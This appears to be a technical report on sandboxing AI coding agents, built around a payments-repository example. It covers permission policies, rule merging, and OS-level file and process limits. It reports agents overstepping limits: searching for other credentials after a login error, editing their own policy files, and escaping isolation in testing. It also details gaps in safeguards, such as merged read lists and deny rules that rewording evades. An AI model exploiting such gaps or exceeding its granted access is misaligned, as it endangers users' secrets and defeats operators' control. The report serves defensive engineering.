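# Sandboxed harnesses for AI agents: declared permissions, context filtering, monitoring and network limits

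## What an agent harness is and why it is put in a sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software that turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, starting a program or sending a network request. A sandbox is an environment that enforces limits on which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Developers run agents inside sandboxes because an agent often has the same access as the person who started it, so one wrong action can delete data, leak a password or take down a service that other people rely on.

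Coding agents, which write and test software, are the best documented kind, and the example from here on is one of them. A company asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some refunds a cent short. The bug is in the payments repository, the folder that holds the program for charging and refunding customers. The repository also contains a test suite (programs that check whether the code behaves as it should) and a secrets file with the live key to the company's account at its payment provider. The code needs dependencies, which are libraries by outside programmers that developers download from a server called a package registry. To fix the bug, the agent has to read the source code, edit a few files, install the dependencies and run the tests. It does not need the live key, and its commands do not need to contact any machine except the registry. If it runs on an ordinary laptop with no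 confinement, it can still use the key and contact other machines.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the loop runs in Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. Applied to the refund bug, the steps are these:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text and data that the model receives at a step. At the start the context holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and the user's request.
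2. The model generates a response. The response is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to do something, here to run the test suite.
3. The harness carries out the call. It starts the tests on the machine and collects their output.
4. The harness appends that output to the context and queries the model again. The name of the failing test is now in the context, so the next tool call may be a request for the file that this test covers.

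The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of calls, and each one adds to the context. When the context gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version and continues.

The safety risks arise at steps 3 and 4. Before step 3, a request to delete a folder is only text, and the harness can still refuse it. At step 4, outside material enters the context, where it stays and influences later requests, whether it is a genuine error message or a sentence that somebody planted. Most controls on an agent apply at one of these two steps or in the operating system that carries out step 3.

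Codex also adds a description of its sandbox to the context, including which folders commands can write to, whether they have network access, and when to ask the user. The description only informs the model. The operating system enforces the sandbox, and would do so even without the description.

### The parts of a harness

Definitions of the harness differ somewhat in breadth. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes tools, memory, sandboxes, permission boundaries and feedback channels, because they all help turn a stateless model, one that keeps nothing between calls, into an agent that can finish a long task. Liu's United Nations University report, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, separates the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is the files, browsers and databases that the agent acts on, and the platform is the commercial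 or institutional channel through which people get the agent. In the example, the payments repository belongs to the environment.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, with eight components. It includes a component only if it recurs across systems, corresponds to a separate mechanism or a separate way of failing, and could plausibly change what the agent can do, how safe it is, how well others can audit it or what it costs. The paper illustrates the components with a web research agent, and the right-hand column below applies them to the payments repository.

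| Component | What it controls | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and planning | Breaking up the task, ordering the steps, stopping | Reproduce the bug, edit the code, run the tests, stop when they pass |
| Context and memory | Information the model receives, and what persists between sessions | The bug report, the files opened so far, the latest test output |
| Tool and action interfaces | Available actions, and how model output becomes an action | Read a file, edit a file, run a command |
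| Operational knowledge | Standing instructions and procedures | A project note asking the agent to leave the secrets file alone |
| Sandboxing | Boundaries on files, network, processes and the host machine | Commands can write only inside the repository and connect only to the registry |
| Permission model | Actions that run automatically, need approval or are off limits | Tests run without a question; publishing the fix needs approval |
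| Verification, evaluation and observability | Checks on the result, and records for diagnosis | A full test run before finishing; a log of every command |
| Execution runtime and lifecycle management | Checkpoints, retries, timeouts | A timeout ends a test run that hangs |

Gertler and colleagues call this a working proposal, and their evidence comes from coding agents, so it may suit an agent that books travel less well than it suits this example. The note in the fourth row, which asks the agent to leave the secrets file alone, is only text in the context, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

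The choice of harness strongly affects what a model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% with one harness and 12% with another. They also cite a safety evaluation that OpenAI built after its models got past isolation controls during internal testing in July 2026. OpenAI found that the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task can fall more than 100-fold under its production harness and system prompt, compared with its research set-up. This is OpenAI's own result from one evaluation, and OpenAI changed the harness and prompt together, so the size of the sandbox's contribution is unknown.

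The table also covers two different things that are called "visibility". *How we contain Claude across products*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the word for both. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, files that the user has not shared are not visible to the agent. According to Anthropic, the same isolation reduces visibility for a customer's security team, whose monitoring software cannot inspect what happens inside. From here on, this report uses "visibility control" for a setting that determines which files, tools, secrets and data the agent can see, and "observability" for operators' ability to reconstruct from records what the agent did and why the harness allowed it. Tighter visibility controls can reduce observability, as they did for Cowork's customers.

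### Where the damage comes from

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Two of them are ways of exceeding instructions, so the four reasons can be grouped into three sources of damage.

An agent can be mistaken about what an action will affect. A user at Anthropic told an agent to cancel "my job"; the agent picked the running job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's. An agent in the payments repository could similarly wipe a test database that it thinks is private but that the whole team shares.

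Prompt injection is text written by an outsider, in a web page, file or tool result, that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a dependency's documentation might contain a line telling coding agents to send configuration files to an unfamiliar address. That line reaches the model at step 4 of the loop, in the same context as the user's request.

An agent may also understand the task well enough but go further than anyone authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. In one logged case, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. The payments agent could do something similar if a test failed because it lacked a provider key. It could take a key from the secrets file and run the test against real customer accounts. Liu describes a slower version, in which an agent continues after the operator's intent has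 changed or after it has reached an explicit approval boundary. This category also includes Anthropic's fourth reason, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, although the company wrote in that post that it did not see this in practice.

A leak caused by a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker can look the same from outside. If a live key leaves the company's network, the log will show a request carrying the key, but finding the cause may take days. This is the main argument for limits that do not depend on the cause. Anthropic observes that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whatever is behind the attempt. More capable models may still need such limits. In Anthropic's experience, they make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

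### Permission rules, sandboxes and written policies

Before a tool call runs, a permission rule allows it, forbids it or sends it to a person for approval. A sandbox restricts what a command can access once it is running. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* distinguishes permission modes from isolation in this way, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* makes the same distinction for Codex.

Permission rules cannot replace a sandbox, as the test suite shows. Suppose a rule allows the command that runs the tests. The harness matches the requested command to the rule and starts the program, and the rule has no effect after that. The tests then load the dependencies, whose code can open any file that the test process can open, including the secrets file. No permission rule applies, because the file is not opened through a tool call. A sandbox still applies, because test runners and package managers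 inherit its limits from the command that started them.

A sandbox must let the agent write inside the repository, so it will also let the agent delete a colleague's unsaved work there. Gertler and colleagues describe this as a permission failure inside an intact sandbox. In the other kind of failure, a process escapes the sandbox's technical boundary, and no approval rule can bring it back under control. Gertler and colleagues therefore object to product descriptions that mention a single "security layer", because a reader cannot tell from them which failure is more likely.

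Products differ in how much the sandbox covers. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. When turned on, it covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead. In its default mode, Codex applies its sandbox automatically and turns off network access. But it does not sandbox tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting outside tools to an agent. Bolin writes that those tools have to enforce their own limits. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns its staff that the most common mistake is to assume that the built-in sandbox restricts everything. In Claude Code, the secrets file therefore needs two separate prohibitions, one for commands and one for the file-reading tool.

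Such prohibitions can be written as a declarative policy, a statement of what the agent may do that is kept separate from the code that enforces it. A policy engine compares each requested action with the policy and returns a decision. Without a policy, a developer might write one check in the file tool that refuses the secrets file, another in the command tool, and perhaps none in a tool that a colleague adds next month. Anyone who wants to know what the agent may do then has to read all of that code. Many policies also use default deny, which means refusing whatever no rule permits, so the colleague's new tool can do nothing until someone adds a rule for it.

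In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues that this layer must be deterministic and sit outside the agent. In his example, which also fits the payments company, a policy at the only exit from the sandbox limits each refund to the original purchase price and each order to one refund. The company can then work out exactly how much money an agent could refund, whatever text gets into its context. Brooker thinks good prompting makes an agent more likely to succeed but cannot provide that kind of bound. He works on agent policy at Amazon Web Services, which sells such a layer, but his argument does not depend on the product. The argument does assume that someone has thought of the right limit, since this policy would still allow a refund to the wrong customer for less than the purchase price.

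### Why approving each action by hand fails

Claude Code started with a simpler defence. It read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Most of its users were developers, who could be expected to understand the commands they were asked to approve. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks, with users paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

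The most commonly cited figure for this is 93%, the share of permission prompts that users approved according to Anthropic's usage records. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic says that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to say no. The comparison is loose, since people can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

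An experiment in the same post provides better evidence because the right answer was known. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester clicked. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

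The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong click mattered little to them, and developers protecting their own payments system might well do better. Low stakes do not explain the decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Selection could explain part of it, if the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who had clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most prompts by default. Even so, the true catch rate could be well above the measured 13.6% and manual approval would still not look like a dependable safeguard.

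Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with these prompts bypassed altogether. An automated reviewer helps such users, but in an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic found that its classifier let 17% through.

A sandbox instead reduces how often the agent asks the user for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The post gives no sample size or period, and the figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions were prevented. With the sandbox on, the payments agent can edit code and run tests without asking, and it asks when a command tries to reach something outside the boundary, such as an unfamiliar server.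 Whoever defines what the agent may reach now has to make in advance most of the decisions that users once made prompt by prompt.

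## Writing an agent's permissions in a policy file

A policy file records decisions about an agent's permissions in advance, as text that the harness can apply and a colleague can review. Claude Code reads its policy from `settings.json` files, and Codex reads its policy from `config.toml`. Course slides from UT Austin divide a policy's contents into two parts. The first defines what the agent can access, using lists of folders and network addresses. The second defines when the agent must ask for permission, using allow, ask and deny rules that often apply to particular commands.

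Products group these settings differently. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a Codex permission profile as a named set of file and network rules, with approvals set separately. Each path in a profile gets one of three values. `read` lets commands read files and list folders, `write` also lets them create, change, rename and delete files, and `deny` blocks reading and writing. The `agent-config.yml` file in GitLab, a platform for hosting and testing code, lists network destinations but no folders, because GitLab sets the file limits itself.

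### A policy for the payments repository

Claude Code's format covers files, network and commands, so the complete example below uses it. The policy belongs to the payments project, and every developer on the team gets it with the code. It assumes that the project is a JavaScript program and that a live key is stored in `secrets.env`. JavaScript's package manager, npm, downloads dependencies from `registry.npmjs.org`. "Bash" is Claude Code's name for the tool that runs shell commands, and an asterisk stands for any text.

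```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "Edit(/src/**)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny":  ["Read(./secrets.env)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["./secrets.env", "~/.ssh", "~/.aws"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"]
    }
  }
}
```

| Entry | Effect |
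|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test)` under allow | The agent may run exactly this command without asking |
| `Edit(/src/**)` under allow | The agent may edit any file in the project's `src` folder without asking |
| `Bash(git push *)` under ask | A person must approve before the agent sends its changes to the shared repository |
| `Read(./secrets.env)` under deny | The agent's file tools cannot open or change the secrets file |
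| `enabled` | Shell commands run inside the sandbox |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` | The agent cannot retry a blocked command outside the sandbox |
| `denyRead` | Commands, and the programs they start, cannot read the secrets file or the folders that usually hold login keys and Amazon cloud credentials |
| `allowedDomains` | Commands may connect to the package registry without asking |

In the sandbox's default mode, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands automatically, so the agent can install dependencies without a prompt even though the policy has no entry for this. `npm test` also runs without a prompt, so its allow rule matters only if the team switches to the mode that keeps the ordinary prompts. The rule for `git push` forces a prompt in either mode. Claude Code also asks about the address of the server that hosts the code, because the push needs to connect to it and it is not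 on the list.

The secrets file appears twice, once for the agent's file tools and once for shell commands. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code merges paths from permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so the second entry may be redundant while the sandbox is on. Keeping both entries makes the intention clear to a reviewer. A test that uses the live key will now fail until the team supplies a test key from somewhere else.

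### How the harness reaches a decision

For each tool call, Claude Code checks the rules in a fixed order, which Anthropic documents:

1. It runs any hooks, which are scripts that the user or organisation has written to inspect calls. A hook can refuse a call, but its approval does not skip the deny and ask rules.
2. It checks the deny rules. One match ends the process with a refusal.
3. It checks the ask rules. A match sends the call to a person.
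4. It checks the allow rules. A match lets the call run.
5. If nothing matches, the permission mode supplies the answer. In Manual mode Claude Code asks the user, except about a built-in set of read-only actions. In a mode called `dontAsk`, it refuses.

Claude Code splits a line such as `npm test && git push` into two commands and checks each against the rules. The line can run without a prompt only if allow rules cover both commands, but a deny or ask rule applies if it matches either one. An ask rule for `git push` therefore triggers a prompt, even if `npm test` alone would run without one.

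Claude Code treats file paths similarly. A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. If a link inside `src` points to `secrets.env`, Claude Code checks both the path the agent requested and the file the link points to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. Permission to edit files in `src` therefore doesn't give the agent access to `secrets.env`. Anthropic says Claude Code also confirms, when it opens the file, that the path still leads to the location it checked.

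Products differ in how they resolve conflicts between a general rule and a narrower one. Suppose the payments repository has a folder of customer exports that the agent should not see, with a subfolder of invented samples that the tests need. In a Codex profile, a `deny` on the exports and a `read` on the samples let the agent read the samples but not the rest of the folder, because the more specific path takes precedence. If two entries name the same path, `deny` overrides `write` and `write` overrides `read`. The equivalent Claude Code permission rules block the samples too, because Claude Code applies the deny rule first, regardless of how specific the allow rule is.

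Claude Code's sandbox lists follow another convention. An `allowRead` entry can permit reads of a folder inside a region that `denyRead` blocks, so commands could read the samples while the agent's own file tools could not. Someone who has learned how one part of the settings file works can easily misread the other.

Checking denials first makes a broad prohibition hard to undo by accident, which helps when several people edit the rules. However, the payments team then has to deny each sensitive export folder by name and leave the samples out of the denials. Codex's convention makes exceptions easier to write, but a reviewer who sees a `deny` on a folder has to search the rest of the profile for narrower entries before concluding that the folder is closed.

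The fallback can also change when someone adds a rule. According to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, GitHub Copilot's sandbox allows every host that isn't explicitly denied if the list has no allow rules for hosts. Once a user adds one, Copilot blocks all hosts that match no allow entry, with a narrow exception for the user's own machine. A developer who adds an allow rule for the registry therefore switches the policy to default deny. This is safer, but the developer may be surprised when a request to an unlisted host fails.

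### What four products allow by default

Few teams write a policy from scratch, so the defaults matter a lot. The entries below come from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, and they apply when the sandbox is running. In Claude Code and Copilot, users have to turn it on unless their organisation does. The Copilot row describes the command-line version. GitHub (2026) announced the public preview of local sandboxing for Copilot on 2 June.

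| Product | Reads | Writes | Network | Who may change the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Almost anywhere | The workspace and temporary folders | None | The user; administrators can restrict the choice of profiles |
| Claude Code | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | The working directory | No domain approved in advance; a prompt at first use | The user, the project and the organisation, each in a separate file |
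| GitLab | Denies SSH login keys; lists no other read restriction | The current directory and `/tmp` | GitLab's own domains and the local machine | People who can merge into the default branch, within administrators' limits |
| GitHub Copilot | The repository and selected system and developer-tool folders | The working directory, Git's records, temporary folders and some caches | Internet open, local network closed | The user, in personal settings; the organisation can impose limits |

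Codex and Claude Code give agents broad read access but block the network, while Copilot restricts reading and leaves the internet open. OpenAI explains in a comment on one of its example profiles that agents need broad access because they can't get any work done without reading the folders that hold common tools. To run the payments tests, an agent must read the JavaScript runtime, npm, their libraries and several configuration files, whose locations vary from one machine to another. A sandbox that blocked everything by default would need a correct list of those locations before the first test could run.

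Broad read access exposes unrelated files on the computer. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default leaves `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh` readable, which is why the example policy names those folders. A closed network limits the harm because a command that reads a cloud credential has few places to send it. The command can still print the credential into the model's context, and tools that run outside the sandbox may have connections that the sandbox does not control. GitLab's broad read access is less worrying because its remote agents run in a job container, not on a developer's laptop.

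None of the four defaults protects `secrets.env`, because the file is inside the repository, where each product lets the agent read. A team that relies on the defaults gets varying degrees of protection for the rest of the computer, but the agent can still read secrets stored in the project.

Both Codex and Claude Code let a team reverse the default. In Codex, a profile can deny the whole disk with `":root" = "deny"` and then grant `":minimal" = "read"`, a set of tool folders that OpenAI maintains. In Claude Code, the project can deny the home directory, where a user's personal files and settings live, and reopen only the project:

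```json
"denyRead":  ["~/"],
"allowRead": ["."]
```

This change may let shell commands read `secrets.env` even though another entry denies that file. The dot makes the entire repository readable again, and the University of Vermont notes in its staff guidance that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`. Keeping the live key outside the repository avoids the problem.

Copilot's default is narrower, but it still grants access to developer-tool settings and caches so that installations and builds work. GitHub says these include the tokens that package managers store. A user can turn this access off, but must then grant access to each location explicitly.

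### Combining rules from several files

An agent usually has more than one policy. In Claude Code, an organisation can deploy managed settings to every machine, each developer has user settings, and each project has its own file. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, managed settings take priority over all the others, except for a few security settings where a stricter value from a lower level still applies. For a setting with a single value, such as whether the sandbox is on, the organisation's value replaces the developer's. If a setting is a list, Claude Code combines the entries from every level.

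Suppose the payments company closes the home directory on all machines but leaves the `work` folder readable, since the repositories are there. Its managed settings contain these two entries:

```json
"denyRead":  ["~/"],
"allowRead": ["~/work"]
```

A developer has trouble with a cloud command-line tool that cannot find its configuration. They add one path to their own settings, and the tool works again:

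```json
"allowRead": ["~/.aws"]
```

Claude Code merges the developer's `allowRead` list with the company's, which reopens `~/.aws` inside the denied home directory without overriding anything the company wrote. Even if the developer later forgets the entry, every sandboxed command the agent runs for them can still read the cloud credentials, including commands in projects that never use the cloud tool.

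The managed setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` prevents this. When the company sets it to `true`, Claude Code ignores `allowRead` entries from users and projects, and only `~/work` stays open. The developer's tool fails again, and they have to ask an administrator. Anthropic offers a similar lock for network domains but none for `excludedCommands`, the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. Developers can always add to that list, so a company that locks the read paths still depends on their judgement about what to add.

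Permission rules are stricter than sandbox lists. If any level denies a tool, no other settings file or command-line option can allow it, so a developer's denial overrides a project's permission. For this reason, the University of Vermont advises its staff to use a managed permission rule for any path that the agent should never touch. However, Anthropic's documentation says that an installed add-on called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks if the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login.

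Let *O* be the destinations or paths that the organisation allows and *D* those that the developer allows. Claude Code normally takes the union *O* ∪ *D*, which grows with each entry. With the lock on, it uses *O* alone. For network hosts, Copilot uses the intersection *O* ∩ *D* if both lists have entries. A connection must then satisfy both lists, so the organisation's device-managed rules can narrow a developer's list but never widen it.

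GitLab lets administrators choose whether projects can add to their list of allowed domains. In flexible mode, GitLab adds the domains that a project allows to the administrator's list, and in strict mode it ignores them. It applies the project's denied domains in both modes. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, has built-in rules for which folders a sandbox can mount, meaning make available inside it. These rules let a developer mount any path, but an enforced organisation policy replaces them completely.

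Intersection is the easiest of these for an organisation to reason about, because it can know the maximum permissions without inspecting developers' settings. But it also produces more failed commands and more requests to administrators. A small team that trusts everyone with the cloud credentials may reasonably prefer the union. People can easily assume the product has one behaviour when it has the other, especially when both kinds of list look the same in the file.

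### Keeping the agent out of its own policy

An agent that can write anywhere in the repository can also edit a policy file stored there. It could do this without any hostile instruction. If an installation fails because a dependency comes from an unlisted domain, the agent could add the domain to `allowedDomains` as an ordinary fix. Unless something blocks that edit, the policy limits the agent only until the agent judges that it should be changed.

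Codex guards against this in its built-in `:workspace` profile, which keeps the `.codex` configuration folder and the `.git` folder read-only while the rest of the workspace stays writable. The `.git` folder holds the version history and can also hold scripts that Git runs automatically, so a change there could take effect later, when a developer uses Git outside the sandbox. A custom profile that extends `:workspace` inherits these protections, which is why OpenAI recommends extending a built-in profile. A team that writes a profile from scratch and makes the whole workspace writable may lose the protections without noticing.

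Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the `settings.json` files at every level and to the managed settings folder. Permission checks protect the configuration folders from the agent's editing tools, but the `bypassPermissions` mode skips the prompts even for these folders. Anthropic tells users to use that mode only in an isolated environment, such as a container or virtual machine.

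GitLab relies on code review. Developers normally work on a branch, a separate line of changes, and merge it into the default branch when it is ready. GitLab's *Agent configuration file syntax* explains that the platform reads `agent-config.yml` only from the default branch, even when the agent is working on another one. If the payments agent added a domain to the copy on its own branch, the change would have no effect until someone merged it. According to GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows*, branch protection and merge approval apply to the file as they do to code.

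This arrangement works only if the reviewer notices the new line. A reviewer checking a bug fix that touches nine source files and one configuration file can easily approve it on the basis of the source files alone. The same GitLab file also names the container image and the setup script for the agent's job, so it deserves closer review than a list of domains would. A team could require a separate approval from a security colleague whenever the file changes.

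A developer who downloads an unfamiliar repository may also receive a Claude Code settings file written by a stranger. Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules in that file immediately, because they can only restrict the agent. It does not apply the allow rules until the developer accepts a dialog that lists them. Copilot avoids this problem by not supporting sandbox settings in a repository, but this also means that a team cannot distribute its sandbox policy with the code.

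### Using one policy with several harnesses

Some companies use more than one coding agent and would prefer to write their rules once. TanStack, a maker of open-source software libraries, offers a format for this purpose. TanStack's *Policy* describes three lists of command patterns, for allow, ask and deny, together with general settings for writing files and using the network. The strictest matching rule wins, and if no rule matches and the author has set no other default, the agent has to ask. A payments policy in this format might begin as follows:

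```ts
commands: {
  allow: ['npm test'],
  ask:   ['npm install'],
  deny:  ['git push *'],
},
default: 'ask',
```

An adapter for each harness translates the policy into that harness's own controls. It produces permission rules for Claude Code, approval and sandbox settings for Codex, and command-line options for Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. These controls do not correspond exactly. When a harness has no equivalent for a rule, the adapter skips the rule, prints a warning and starts the agent anyway.

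According to TanStack, if a policy contains only denials and defaults to `allow`, Codex and Grok Build still approve commands automatically and do not enforce the denials. A developer could write a rule against `git push`, see it work in Claude Code, then switch the project to Codex, where it would not be enforced. The warning would still appear, but there may be nobody watching for it in an automated job. TanStack recommends using Claude Code where every denied command must be blocked, and relying on the surrounding sandbox for protection elsewhere.

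The meaning of `ask` can change when a policy is translated for a particular sandbox. One of TanStack's sandbox providers enforces network rules through a proxy that can only permit or refuse a connection, so the adapter gives it the same list of permitted hosts for `ask` as for `deny`. The harness still handles questions about tools and commands. The `deny` list includes the model provider's address, among others, because the agent could not work without it.

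Skipping an unsupported rule keeps the agent working, but the effect depends on whether the rule allowed or denied an action. Losing an allow rule causes an extra prompt if the default is to ask, while losing a deny rule gives the agent access it was meant not to have if the default is to allow. Codex and Copilot are stricter within their own sandboxes and refuse to run a command under a policy that the operating system cannot enforce. A portable format could do the same for deny rules. Until it does, a policy that allows named actions and asks about everything else will translate more safely than one made up of deny rules.

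### Review and common mistakes

The main advantage of a policy file is that people can read it. The payments policy is under twenty lines, and a colleague who has never used Claude Code could guess what most of it means. If the team keeps the file with the code, the version history also records who added each domain and when.

But a rule can look right and fail to do what the developer intended. In Claude Code's permission rules, a path with one leading slash starts from a folder associated with the settings file, and an absolute path needs two slashes. A developer who puts `Read(/secrets/**)` under deny in their user settings therefore blocks a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's secrets readable. In the sandbox settings in the same file, one slash means an absolute path, as usual. To stop Claude Code from searching the `docs` folder, a developer needs a `Read` rule, because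 Claude Code does not apply a rule such as `Grep(docs/**)` to searches.

Command patterns are especially unreliable because a rule matches the text of a command, and the same program can usually be started with different text. Anthropic says a deny rule covers the form its agent normally produces and should not be treated as a security boundary around the program. The `git push` rule in the example will catch the ordinary case, which is what a prompt before publishing is for. If pushing without approval would be a serious breach, the team also needs a limit that does not depend on the command's wording, such as a network rule or an account that lacks permission to push.

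A Codex profile can deny every file ending in `.env`, but on Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for the matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth that the user sets. The rule would presumably miss a secrets file in a deeper folder. If a Copilot policy denies a file that does not yet exist, Copilot creates a folder with that name, which then interferes with creating the file.

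The vendors document these mistakes but don't give figures for how often people make them. They have also built some tools to catch them. Claude Code warns at startup about rules that don't name a known tool, and its `/permissions` command lists each rule with the file it came from. Copilot's `/sandbox policy` command displays the combined result of the user's settings, the automatic grants and the organisation's rules. Adding `npm install` to that command shows which extra folders the installation would get access to, without running it.

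The payments team should also test the policy, since displaying it cannot confirm that the rules match what the team intended. They can put a dummy value in `secrets.env` and ask the agent to read it, once with its file tool and once with a short script. Both attempts should fail. The test is worth repeating whenever somebody changes the policy or updates the harness.

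## How the operating system enforces file and process limits

Once a permission rule has let the payments agent's `npm test` start, only the operating system can stop it from accessing the wrong files. The kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out file, process and network operations for every program. To write to a file, for example, a program has to make a system call, which the kernel can deny. The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex set which calls the kernel denies.

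### From the policy file to a refused write

Suppose one of the refund tests has a bug and tries to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of startup commands in the developer's home folder. On a Mac running Claude Code, this happens:

1. Claude Code merges the paths in the sandbox settings with those in the permission rules.
2. It translates the result into a profile for Seatbelt, the sandboxing system in macOS.
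3. It starts `npm test` under that profile. npm starts the JavaScript runtime, which loads the tests and the dependencies, and every process in this chain inherits the same limits.
4. The faulty test asks the kernel to open `~/.bashrc` for writing. The file is outside the working directory, so the kernel returns an error and leaves the file as it was.
5. The test fails, and the model receives the error with the rest of the test output.

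Vaughan (2026) describes a similar process in *Inside the Codex Sandbox*. The Codex harness detects the platform, runs the command under the matching mechanism, and then checks the exit code and error output.

Some agents check file access outside the kernel, where the protection is weaker. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four general-purpose assistants modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine and accepts third-party extensions. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so anything that takes over the text processing can also interfere with the check. The paper leaves out coding agents on the grounds that they are more tightly controlled. However, Claude Code's built-in file tools are fairly similar, because the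 harness itself checks their paths.

### Seatbelt on macOS

macOS includes Seatbelt, so Mac users have nothing to install. The profile is a text file, and Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, notes that Codex can change the sandbox's rules simply by generating a different file. The sandboxed process still uses the Mac's own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let it out.

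Anthropic's sandbox runtime is a separate package that applies the mechanisms of Claude Code's built-in sandbox to any program. It blocks writes to `.git/hooks`, where Git keeps its automatic scripts. On a Mac, this also covers a library's repository that the payments agent downloads in the middle of a session, because Seatbelt checks each write when it happens.

According to Anthropic, command-line tools written in Go, including GitHub's `gh` and Google's `gcloud`, may fail to verify security certificates under Seatbelt. The documented remedy is usually to add them to `excludedCommands`, which runs them without a sandbox.

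### Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp on Linux

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so harnesses combine several kernel features.

A namespace gives a process its own view of part of the system. A process in its own mount namespace can access only the folders the launcher placed there, and one in its own network namespace cannot use the host's network connections. The small program bubblewrap sets up namespaces without administrator rights, then starts a command inside them. Claude Code uses bubblewrap to isolate files on Linux.

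Landlock lets a process give up access to parts of the file system. The kernel then refuses requests outside the remaining paths, and the process cannot regain access for the rest of its lifetime (Help Net Security, *Nono*, 2026). Landlock needs Linux kernel 5.13 or later, according to a comparison of code sandboxes by Vaughan (2026).

seccomp filters system calls by type. It can stop a program from opening network connections, for example, but it cannot read the file path in a request, so it complements Landlock and cannot replace it. In Claude Code the seccomp filter is optional and blocks Unix domain sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. One such socket controls Docker, and a command that can use it effectively has access to the whole host. A payments developer who installs bubblewrap but not the filter leaves these channels open.

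Codex uses bubblewrap for namespaces, Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls, according to *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, November 2025) named only Landlock and seccomp. OpenAI now tells Linux users to install bubblewrap before using Codex.

Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs until an administrator adds a security profile that permits it. Inside a container without special privileges, bubblewrap may fail to start unless the team sets `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`. That setting lets sandboxed commands see information about other processes, and Anthropic recommends it only where the outer container already provides enough isolation.

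Anthropic's sandbox runtime also protects less on Linux than on a Mac. On Linux, it builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch, with a shallow search for nested repositories. If the payments agent later clones a library, the runtime does not protect the new repository's `.git/hooks`.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox, so users had to approve nearly every command or let the agent run without restrictions. OpenAI considered and rejected three existing Windows features. AppContainer suits applications whose access needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may start Git, Python or any build tool. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop, separate from the developer's actual files and tools, and isn't included in Windows Home. Integrity levels would have required marking the whole workspace as low-trust, which would have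 let any low-trust program on the computer write there.

OpenAI built its own sandbox around security identifiers (SIDs), the identities that Windows uses in file permissions. Codex creates an artificial SID that belongs to no person and gives it write access to the workspace. It then starts commands with a write-restricted token, which is a record of identity and privileges. Windows then allows a write only if both the account running the command and at least one SID on the token's restricted list have permission to write to the file. That list contains the artificial SID, the login session's SID and the SID for "Everyone".

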